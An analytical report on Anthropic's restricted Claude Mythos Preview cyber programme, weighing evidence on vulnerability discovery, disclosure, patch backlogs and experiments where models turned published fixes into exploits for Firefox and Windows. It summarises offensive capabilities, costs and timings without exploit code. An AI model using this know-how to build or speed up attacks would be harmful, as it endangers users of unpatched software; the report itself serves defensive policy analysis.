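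Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, enough for about 5,000 searches on the scale of the OpenBSD one. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised a public report within 90 days, and partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could.

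The expansion on 2 June added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Since October 2026 Anthropic has run a broader scheme with three levels of access, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as incident response and checking reported vulnerabilities. Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks and develop exploits, and it allows each of them up to 75 users. Specialized Access, to which Glasswing members are moving, covers authorised testing of systems such as power grids. It allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application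 with the US government. Extortion and the mass destruction of data remain prohibited at every level.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

Carlini and colleagues argue that giving the model to defenders first lets them start securing the most important systems before attackers have anything similar. The argument depends on several premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

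Access has to stay with the defenders, because a stolen account would give an attacker much of what the policy was meant to withhold. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, citing Bloomberg, reported attempts to reach the model without authorisation within weeks of the announcement. Expanding the project to more organisations protects more software but also adds places where access could leak. If, for illustration, each organisation had an independent 0.5% chance of losing control of its access in a given period, the chance of at least one loss among *n* organisations would be 1 − 0.995^*n*, which is about 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200.

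The value of giving defenders the model first also depends on how soon rivals match it. Defenders would gain almost nothing if rivals did so within days. If nobody else could match it for many years, there would be less reason to hurry and a stronger case for keeping the model restricted. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went on general sale 16 days after the Mythos announcement, so whether defenders had a useful head start depends on how close GPT-5.5 was to Mythos in capability.

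Even a long head start helps only if defenders install fixes for the flaws they find. By June, Anthropic was describing checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the bottleneck. A backlog considerably weakens the case for a head start, because attackers can still independently find and exploit a known flaw until it is repaired. Access must also reach the defenders who need it. About 200 organisations had access after the expansion, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. Attackers who find the partners' software harder to break into can target other organisations' software instead.

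Defenders also need to remove some of the same flaws that attackers would have found. The Firefox test offers some evidence of this overlap, since the model kept choosing the same two flaws from different starting points. But if a large program contains far more exploitable flaws than anyone can find in a few months, an attacker with a similar model may find flaws the defenders missed.

Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more than attackers eventually. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of random inputs to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool. The comparison is less convincing for software that nobody maintains or that its owners cannot easily update, where giving defenders a head start may only postpone the harm.

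The most disputed premise is that Mythos Preview could do something that attackers could not already do with public models.

### How far ahead of the trend it was

Epoch AI tried to measure the model's lead by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index, which allows comparisons between models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. It fitted a straight line to the leading scores since early 2025 and measured how far above the line Mythos Preview scored. If the line is *a* + *bt* at month *t*, a model released in month *t*₀ with score *s* is (*s* − *a*)/*b* − *t*₀ months ahead of the line.

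By this measure Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Because the intervals overlap, the size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is rather uncertain from the index alone. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, ordinary progress would reach the same level around November 2026, slightly before the earliest date in Anthropic's June forecast.

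Some early comparisons made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look closer in cyber ability than they were. Evaluators had tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the early one was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger, and a newer checkpoint completed both of the AI Security Institute's first two ranges. Critics who relied on the early results were right about the checkpoint tested, but it was weaker than the model Anthropic was restricting. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also near the maximum, which made the remaining difference look smaller.

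Harder tests of exploitation appeared only after the decision. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no public benchmark was difficult enough when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model later achieved full code execution on 21. Only one other model achieved this on any flaw, and it did so on two, using a proprietary scaffold instead of the standard one. ExploitGym gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws in a wider range of software, with some standard protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15.

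These results are the best public evidence that the model was exceptional at developing exploits. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, although the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts. Both tests give the model a known flaw, so they reveal little about whether it is as good at finding new ones.

The evidence on discovery is thinner. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a former penetration tester's review of the sceptics' arguments, cites tests by the security firm XBOW in which Mythos Preview found substantially more flaws than GPT-5.5 when working from source code alone. XBOW also found GPT-5.5 much cheaper to run and probably the better choice for most purposes. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations rose sharply after April, but spending on finding them also did. The extra spending could have produced much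 of that increase even with an older model.

### Whether public models find the same flaws

Several groups tested whether public models could find the flaws that Anthropic had described. David and Gervais (2026) ran the most controlled test, in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. Three security companies also published tests: Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic’s Mythos findings with public models*, and AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort. The tests differ mainly in how much of the search the researchers had already done for the models.

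| Test | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| David and Gervais | The file or files containing the flaw | 6 of 54 attempts found the intended flaw |
| Semgrep | The whole file, then only the relevant function | No model found the flaw in the file; none did so reliably in the function |
| Vidoc Security | Code in chunks, with a standard review procedure | The firm says GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 reproduced representative findings |
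| Fort | The relevant function, with background | All eight models found a FreeBSD flaw; one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw |

David and Gervais tested three models on six flaws, chosen because they had enough public evidence to grade the answers. Each model had three attempts at each flaw, for a total of 18. GPT-5.5 succeeded in five attempts, a model the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in one, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model, succeeded in none. The identifier given in the paper's methods belongs to a Claude Opus 4 model from May 2025, so the Claude result may understate what a 2026 Claude model could do.

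The models produced 53 candidate reports in total. Most described a plausible problem in the right file but missed the flaw that the maintainers had fixed. The test is therefore informative about how hard it is to choose among suspicious pieces of code, but much less so about whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed. Each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes, and no successes in three attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 71%. The researchers did not run Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so their results cannot show how much better it would have done. They attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to an unknown mix of the model, its scaffold and the search budget.

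Fort's test started much closer to the answer. It showed that small, cheap models can recognise a fairly simple flaw once someone has isolated the right function, and that one of them could also analyse a subtle flaw. The prompt for the OpenBSD flaw hinted at the relevant kind of error. Fort acknowledges that the experiment does not show that the models can search a whole project on their own.

A follow-up exposed a more serious limitation. Fort gave six of the models both the flawed FreeBSD function and the corrected version, three times each. All six reported the flaw every time it was present, but three also reported it every time it was absent, so their reports can't be used to tell whether the code is vulnerable. Only one model was right every time. In a project with thousands of functions, the real flaws would be hard to find unless something else filtered out the false alarms. Fort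 concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells such a system, but the result agrees with what Riegler and colleagues found when they removed the hand-made parts of their pipeline.

These tests cast doubt on the idea that only Mythos Preview could find the published flaws, at least when an expert has narrowed the search. But none of them required a model to build a working exploit, so they did not measure the ability that worried Anthropic most, which Cheng and colleagues describe as turning flaws into complete attacks. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may lie largely in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which would greatly reduce the work of checking its reports.

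Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data whose code other AI tools had already searched. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview worked better than the earlier tools. Curl is an unusually well-checked and fairly narrow program, so the result may be due as much to curl as to the model. However, in a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort reported that AISLE's system found six more vulnerabilities in curl after the maintainers had fixed what Mythos Preview found. That counts against the hope that defenders and attackers will find the same flaws, because an attacker using a different system could still find a vulnerability that Mythos Preview had missed.

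## What Project Glasswing changed in disclosure and repair

Enough public records now exist to check part of the case for giving defenders a head start. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tested whether the firms with access to Claude Mythos Preview published more flaws, repaired them as quickly as before and faced fewer attacks.

### Comparing firms with and without the model

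The study uses the CVE List, an international register that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier called a CVE. The study covers all 176,384 CVEs published from January 2024 to October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database. Mosk assigned each flaw to the firm whose product it affects, so a flaw that Google's researchers find in Apple's software counts as Apple's.

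The firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk subtracted the change over the same months at 267 Chinese firms, because better public models or other changes might have raised every firm's count. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join. It also bars Russian firms, but adding nine of those to the comparison makes almost no difference because they published only ten flaws in the main period, October 2025 to September 2026.

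For each firm and month, the study measures log(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of flaws published. Adding 1 keeps months with no disclosures in the data, and taking the logarithm lets the study compare proportional growth across firms of very different sizes. After adjusting for each firm's usual level and for changes that affected all firms in a given month, Mosk estimated the effect of access at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. The partners averaged 29 flaws a month before the launch, so this is about 36 more per firm per month.

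Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe. These firms resemble the partners more closely, but the comparison has to stop in May 2026 because Anthropic did not name the organisations it added on 2 June, and some of the 26 may have been among them. The table converts Mosk's estimates into percentages.

| Comparison group | Period | Estimated rise in partners' disclosures |
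|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | 120% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | 120% |
| 27 best-known Chinese technology firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | About 90% |
| Chinese firms, with the effect of Claude Opus 4.6 separated out | October 2025 to September 2026 | 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China | October 2025 to May 2026 | 40% |
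| Chinese firms, with a false launch date in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | None |

The figure for the large firms is lower mainly because it covers only the first two months of access. The effect was also smaller in those months when Mosk measured it against the Chinese firms, at 27% and then 68%. At least one of the 26 firms that Mosk counts as lacking access, Cloudflare, also already had the model. Anthropic named it in May as an example of what its partners had found. Misclassifying firms in this way makes the effect look smaller than it was.

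### How much of the rise to credit to the model

Published high-impact flaws rose the most, by about 150%, or 23 more per firm per month. This category is broad because Mosk includes any flaw whose potential damage scores above the median. But flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely, without an account or the victim's help, also roughly doubled, so the partners were not just publishing trivial flaws. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that they were not clearing an old backlog either.

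The most direct sign that the model helped is that flaws credited to the partners' own staff rose from about 4 per firm per month to 32. However, these make up only about a third of the raw increase. Flaws credited to outsiders rose from 18 to 54, which is a larger share of it, and most outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview. Some worked for other organisations that did. Others may have been newcomers who pointed improving public tools at the largest vendors, in which case Mosk's estimate credits Mythos Preview with some of their work. (These raw averages grew by more than 36 in total because Microsoft and Google published so many flaws, whereas the logarithmic estimate gives every firm equal weight.)

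Another possible explanation is Claude Opus 4.6, a public model that the partners could use from February 2026 but Chinese firms could not. When Mosk separated the change since February from the change since the partners gained access to Mythos Preview, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell to 63%. Access to Mythos Preview fairly clearly increased disclosures, but the size of the increase is much less certain.

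Anthropic also chose the partners instead of selecting them at random. It picked firms that make some of the world's most widely used software. These firms may have spent more on security in 2026 for other reasons. A difference between them and the Chinese firms that appeared in the spring of 2026 would bias the result, though a constant difference would not. The test with a false launch date makes an earlier divergence less likely, but it cannot detect anything else that changed when the partners gained access. The results may not apply to smaller organisations, which have fewer people to act on what a model finds.

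Disclosure rules also differ between the countries. Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws to a government ministry within two days and has banned researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. Because these rules were the same before and after the launch, they do not bias the comparison. If China had tightened them in April, the partners' relative increase would look too large, but Mosk found no sign of this. The number of flaws that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the share published by independent bodies, which do not need the vendor's cooperation, barely changed. Flaws that the authorities withheld entirely would not appear in any public data.

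### Outside researchers turned to other software

Many vendors pay outsiders who report flaws in their products. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' software published 57% fewer flaws in that software than researchers with no such history, but about two and a half times as many in other vendors' software outside China. They were no less likely to be active in a given month. This suggests that the partners' access indirectly benefited firms without it.

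The effect is small in absolute terms. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on the partners' code, it is about one fewer partner flaw every two years. Some of the decline may have begun before the launch. The decline is compatible with the rise in outside reports to the partners, because most of that rise came from people with no credited flaw in 2024.

### A smaller share exploited, but the same number

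Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change significantly, so the lower share is not evidence that attacks fell.

The share can fall in this way when the partners publish more flaws, even if attackers exploit just as many. Before the launch, the partners together published about 343 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those (1.9%) within three months. In April and May, the partners published about 675 a month, and attackers still exploited about 6.5 of those (1.0%) within three months.

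The two main results also come from different comparisons. Mosk used Chinese firms as the comparison group for the fall in the one-month share, with flaws published up to August. For the number of flaws exploited, he used the large firms outside China, with data up to May, because attackers had exploited too few of the Chinese firms' flaws for a reliable count.

The counts are imprecise. Mosk's standard errors imply that the change in the number exploited within three months could be anywhere from a 68% fall to a 38% rise. For exploitation within one month, the range is from a 54% fall to a 164% rise. His statement that the data rule out a doubling of attacks therefore holds only for the three-month window. He calls the fall in the share suggestive.

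These results give some reassurance that publishing more flaws did not lead to many more attacks, even though the number of partner flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. They do not show that Project Glasswing prevented attacks, because prevention should reduce the number of zero-days that attackers use, and Mosk found no reduction. A real fall could take longer to appear, since the partners have only about four of these zero-days a month and attackers probably prepared many of the 2026 cases before the launch. The share of flaws that are zero-days is a poor guide to prevention because defenders often discover zero-days by noticing attacks. Scanning code adds flaws that were discovered without an attack, so it lowers the share even if it stops no attacks.

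Fixing flaws that nobody is attacking still helps if attackers would have found the same ones later. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) notes that the security researcher Eric Rescorla was already questioning this in 2004. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that different finders increasingly discover the same flaws, but gives no figures.

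### Flaws that partners found but have not published

Mosk's data include a flaw only once it is public. By 22 May, about a month after the project started, Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mosk's estimate of 36 extra disclosures a month per firm implies about 470 a month across the 13 firms he studied. At that rate, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months.

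This comparison probably exaggerates the backlog. The 10,000 flaws came from a larger group of organisations, and the 13 firms' total output reached about 1,900 a month between June and September. Some flaws may never receive a CVE, even after they are repaired. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems by May, 400 of them serious, but averaged only about one CVE a month from June to September, probably because many of the bugs were in services it runs itself.

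The number of flaws found has kept growing. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the project's total at at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. The May figure is not directly comparable because it covered only serious flaws. Information about the partners' repairs is less complete. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws it found in Firefox 150 while testing the model, and one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

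Project Glasswing's partners had to keep their findings inside the programme until May, when Anthropic allowed them to share findings with regulators, maintainers and the public (Quartz, 2026). In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail. Outsiders cannot check the largest numbers, as with the findings announced in April.

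Mosk found no slowdown in the repair of flaws that did become public. He used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to vendors and records the date. The results rule out an increase of more than about 13% in the partners' typical repair time. The estimate for the share of flaws repaired within 90 days is too uncertain to add much. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to package the partners' open-source fixes for users.

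These times are a poor guide to how many flaws remain unfixed. A team that repairs ten flaws in two weeks each and ignores ninety others has the same average repair time as a team that repairs all hundred in two weeks each. Sistany describes something similar among organisations that install patches, where the median time to close a known flaw stayed at nine days while the share of flaws closed fell.

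### Thousands of reports, hundreds of fixes

Anthropic publishes fuller figures for its own scanning of open-source software, which it counts separately from the partners' work. The table compares the totals from May with the latest ones.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
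| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Anthropic sent six to seven new reports for every additional fix. If maintainers kept fixing flaws at the same average pace and received no new reports, they would need nearly four years to fix the rest.

In May Anthropic blamed the low number of fixes on overloaded maintainers, how recent the reports were, and patches it had missed. The age of the reports now explains less, because even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, about three in five of those early reports would still have no known fix more than five months later. Some of them may have been duplicates, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many from its November totals.

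Outside counts of fixes are lower than Anthropic's. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who found only 217 fixes after seven months. In September, VulnCheck had counted 202 by reading Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures. Anthropic's total is probably higher because it includes patches that maintainers released without an advisory. The lower count supports Poireault's headline for the open-source work but not for the whole project, since Mozilla alone made 271 fixes.

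Reports also accumulate before they reach maintainers. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and judged 94% of those reviewed to be real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after review. The confirmed flaws include duplicates and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges it is holding back many real ones because it lacks the capacity to report them.

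Maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to understand each report, design a fix and release it. They were already dealing with many poor-quality AI-generated reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies can fix flaws much faster in code they own. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a business's code and suggests fixes, customers used a public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the customers also did not have to coordinate with an outside maintainer.

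### Deadlines, human checks and the flow of reports

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for reporting flaws in other people's software. OpenAI introduced its policy in June 2025, and its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that more capable AI will make such rules necessary. The two companies' rules differ most on deadlines. The table compares OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) with Anthropic's new policy and the rules it replaces.

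| Rule | Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | Anthropic, reports made from 1 January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for publication | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | No fixed deadline; usually waits for consent |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | 7 days | May publish without consent |
| Wait between patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days | No fixed period |
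| Maintainer does not reply | Contacts an outside coordinator after 30 days | Contacts an outside coordinator after 15 days | May inform authorities or the public |
| Human check | A researcher generally confirms each finding | Same | An engineer reviews each report of a machine-found flaw |
| Large volumes | Tries to agree a pace with the maintainer | Same | No stated limit |

False reports waste maintainers' time, so human checks matter more as the number of reports grows. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports (63%) without having one of the outside firms check them, and it warns that these may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a scanning service that sends its results straight to open-source projects that apply for it. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, so maintainers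 who receive them are under somewhat less time pressure but have to check the findings themselves.

Anthropic defends the shorter deadlines by arguing that AI can help write fixes and that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If attackers will soon find the flaw anyway, keeping it secret for 90 days protects users less than it once did.

The case against shorter disclosure deadlines is that many maintainers cannot work any faster. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises an older economic model in which the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make it act. Shortening the deadline helps if a vendor has the staff to fix a flaw but gives it low priority. If a volunteer maintainer has no more time to give, a shorter deadline could let attackers learn of the flaw before a fix exists.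 This is a serious risk for the open-source projects in Anthropic's backlog, since maintainers have told the company that they lack capacity.

Anthropic's other rules reduce the risk. The company includes a suggested patch where it can, offers extensions to maintainers who are making progress, and promises to work out a separate timetable for software that is hard to update. On 16 November it also said that some high- and critical-severity reports had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and gave their maintainers another 30 days. The effect of the new deadlines will not be visible until 2027.

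### Whether automated repair can catch up

Sistany argues that flaws have become cheap to find, so the shortage is now in the capacity to fix them. He measures this by remediation coverage, the share of identified flaws that have been fixed. He is mainly concerned with flaws that a company knows about when it releases a product, but the share of flaws Anthropic reported in open-source software that have been patched is a similar measure.

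The unfixed flaws may also be more dangerous than a random sample. Teams tend to do the easy repairs first. A flaw in a program's basic design is hard to fix because so much else depends on it, and an attacker may value it for the same reason. Sistany notes exceptions, such as simple memory errors in code that reads files from strangers, which are easy to repair and valuable to attack. A list of confirmed but unfixed flaws is worth stealing because it saves an attacker the work of searching. The fingerprints in Anthropic's public ledger hide the details from readers, but someone who breaks into the underlying records could still see them.

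AI might also reduce the work of repair. Sistany cites research systems that produce plausible patches for more than 80% of the flaws in some benchmarks. Those benchmarks use flaws that someone has already located and can reproduce, and a patch counts as plausible if it stops the known attack and passes the existing tests. Maintainers must also check that the patch does not break something else, adapt it to older supported versions and schedule a release. Sistany thinks these steps account for most of the work, but he knows of no published breakdown that would prove it. His argument fails if writing the patch takes most of the work instead.

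The evidence from Project Glasswing supports him more on volunteer projects than on large vendors. The open-source backlog tripled in just over five months. Mosk's partners published more than twice as many flaws and their repairs did not measurably slow, although their unpublished backlog could still be growing.

Landolt and colleagues' model shows why this affects the value of early access. In it, a defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Giving both sides a new AI model at the same time does not help the defender, because the attacker still has fewer steps to complete, but giving it to the defender first does. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the estimates of AI ability come from a panel of language models, not measurements.

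The damage from each attack in the model is *d*(1 − *c*), where *d* is the damage when no machine has the patch and *c* is the share of machines that have installed it. Until the defender releases a patch, *c* is zero, so finding a flaw early does not by itself reduce the damage. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project had found many vulnerabilities but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It now offers open-source projects free scans and proposed patches. The patches should help maintainers who have time to test and release them, but more scanning could lengthen the queue for those who do not.

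## The gap between a published fix and an updated machine

An attacker can compare the software before and after an update to narrow the search for a flaw from the whole program to the small part that changed. Every flaw that Project Glasswing's partners fix therefore gives attackers something new to study until users install the update. *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Mozilla has issued more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025.

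Working back from a patch to an exploit used to take scarce expertise and a lot of time. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking products, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. An organisation that installed updates within a month was safe from many such attacks. If models cut the work to hours, the same organisation is exposed even though its habits have not changed. An assessment that ignores installation time would miss this increase in exposure.

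### Eighteen Firefox patches and 21 Windows patches

To measure how much models speed up this work, Xiao and colleagues gave six Claude models 18 recent fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It did not receive the private bug report or the maintainers' test for the flaw, and it had no internet access.

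The researchers gave the model three attempts per flaw at each of two stages. In the first, the model had to crash the old engine but not the repaired one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. In the second, it had to gain enough control of the old engine to read a secret that the engine should not be able to reach.

Claude Mythos Preview passed the first stage for 14 flaws and the second for eight. It produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. If an attacker had started when Mozilla published the fix for the flaw used in that first exploit, users would have waited another 18 days for the browser update.

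Anthropic's public models did much worse at the second stage, even with their safeguards off. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed the engine for 11 flaws but exploited only two. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 exploited one each, and the rest exploited none. The public models are improving, however. Opus 4.5 had crashed the engine for only two flaws.

The times somewhat overstate the models' speed because they combine each model's fastest successful attempt at each stage and leave out the failures. Luck probably mattered less for Mythos Preview than for the others. When the researchers repeated the first stage 50 times per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so on only one. The researchers did not repeat the second stage in this way.

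The Windows test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The models worked from the compiled software before and after each patch, an automatic reconstruction of its code, and Microsoft's short public advisory. All 21 flaws were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and could let someone with a limited account take full control of the machine. The flaws dated from January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended, so the models could not have had the answers in their training data.

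Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws. For eight of the flaws, it built a full exploit chain, a sequence of steps ending in complete control. Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and no full chain. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the longest of the eight took about 5.7 hours. The crashes cost roughly $2,200 in model use, and the full chains cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per chain.

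Organisations that cannot install every patch at once may use the vendor's ratings to decide which to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14, and took full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings, which assume human attackers, may need to change. Most of their evidence for this is crashes rather than working exploits, but a low rating is now a weaker reason to delay a patch.

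### Six Firefox releases and an open-weight model

Few people could use Mythos Preview in June. By October, Epoch AI had run a similar experiment with GLM 5.3, a model that Z.ai released in August and that anyone can download (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM 5.3 scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

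Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them, and labels them as ordinary improvements. In *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that GLM 5.3 was given each Firefox version, a few simple tools and all the information public on the day of release. It was told to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, and then worked without help for up to 48 hours. It therefore had to recognise which changes repaired security flaws, whereas Anthropic's researchers had selected the fixes in advance.

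GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and attacking each version cost about $1,000 in computing. No provider's safeguards intervened, including Z.ai's.

The six successes are weaker evidence than six independent tests would be. On the most recent versions, the attacks needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. Cornelißen reports that the model rediscovered this flaw by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI told Mozilla, which repaired the flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the repair to make similar attacks substantially harder, but it is not known whether GLM 5.3 could compromise the new version.

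The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome would withstand a better model or better instructions. But the failure does mean the $1,000 figure applies to Firefox in autumn 2026, not to browsers in general.

### Why the two results are hard to compare

| | Xiao and colleagues: Firefox | Xiao and colleagues: Windows | Ament and colleagues: Firefox |
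|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful model | Mythos Preview, for vetted partners only | Mythos Preview, for vetted partners only | GLM 5.3, free to download |
| Target | JavaScript engine alone | Kernel, without source code | Whole browser |
| Choice of flaw | Researchers chose | Researchers chose | Model chose |
| Success criterion | Control of the engine | Full control, starting from a limited account | Web page that takes a file from a visitor's computer |
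| Result | 8 of 18 flaws | 8 of 21 flaws | 6 of 6 releases |
| Time | Under 1 hour for the first, about 12 hours for all | Up to 5.7 hours | 12 to 48 hours |
| Cost | Not published | About $2,000 per exploit | About $1,000 per release |

Anthropic counted flaws and Epoch AI counted releases, so GLM 5.3's perfect record does not show that it is a better attacker than Mythos Preview. An attacker needs only one workable route into a release. If a model can exploit each fix with an independent probability *p*, its chance of exploiting at least one of *n* fixes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Opus 4.8 succeeded on two of 18, so its *p* is about 0.11. With 20 similar fixes to choose from, its chance of at least one success would be about 91%.

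The calculation is only illustrative, because some flaws are much harder to exploit than others and a complete attack on a browser usually takes more than one. But it shows why a release can carry a high risk even when the score per flaw is low, and why publishing many more fixes gives attackers more chances.

The costs also exclude the work of preparing the tests. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, or at least $17,000 per release, including preliminary testing and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal could skip some of this work but might lack the researchers' skill. Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no specialised expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their results are better evidence that such a person could run the system than that they could build it.

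### From a working exploit to an attack

Xiao and colleagues point out that a real campaign also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Finding targets means learning who runs the vulnerable version and which of them are worth attacking. Delivery depends on the exploit. The web page in Epoch AI's test harms only people who open it in an affected version of Firefox, and the Windows exploits are useful only to someone who already has a limited account on the machine. The attacker must then avoid detection by security software and staff long enough to achieve something. Neither experiment included anyone trying to stop the attack.

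These steps take time and money, so a count of working exploits overstates the number of attacks that would follow. Mosk's data on the Glasswing partners provide some evidence for this. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds, while the number that attackers used did not change significantly, though the data mostly predate GLM 5.3. Some of the work can also carry over between campaigns, in which case it would delay an experienced group less than a new one.

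### Time to an exploit against time to installation

The time a model needs to produce an exploit matters to an assessment only in comparison with the time users need to install the fix. Let *E* be the number of days from when a fix becomes visible until an attacker has a working exploit, and let *F*(*t*) be the share of machines with the fix after *t* days. The share of machines still exposed when the exploit is ready is then 1 − *F*(*E*). Tests of models help estimate *E*, but *F* depends on vendors and users.

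| Software or organisations | Published delay |
|---|---|
| Firefox, early 2026 | Median of 19 days from public fix to release |
| Windows Autopatch | 7 days to offer a patch to 90% of devices; forced restart on day 11 |
| Organisations in Verizon's data | Median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully |
| Router firmware and phone operating systems | Often weeks or months |

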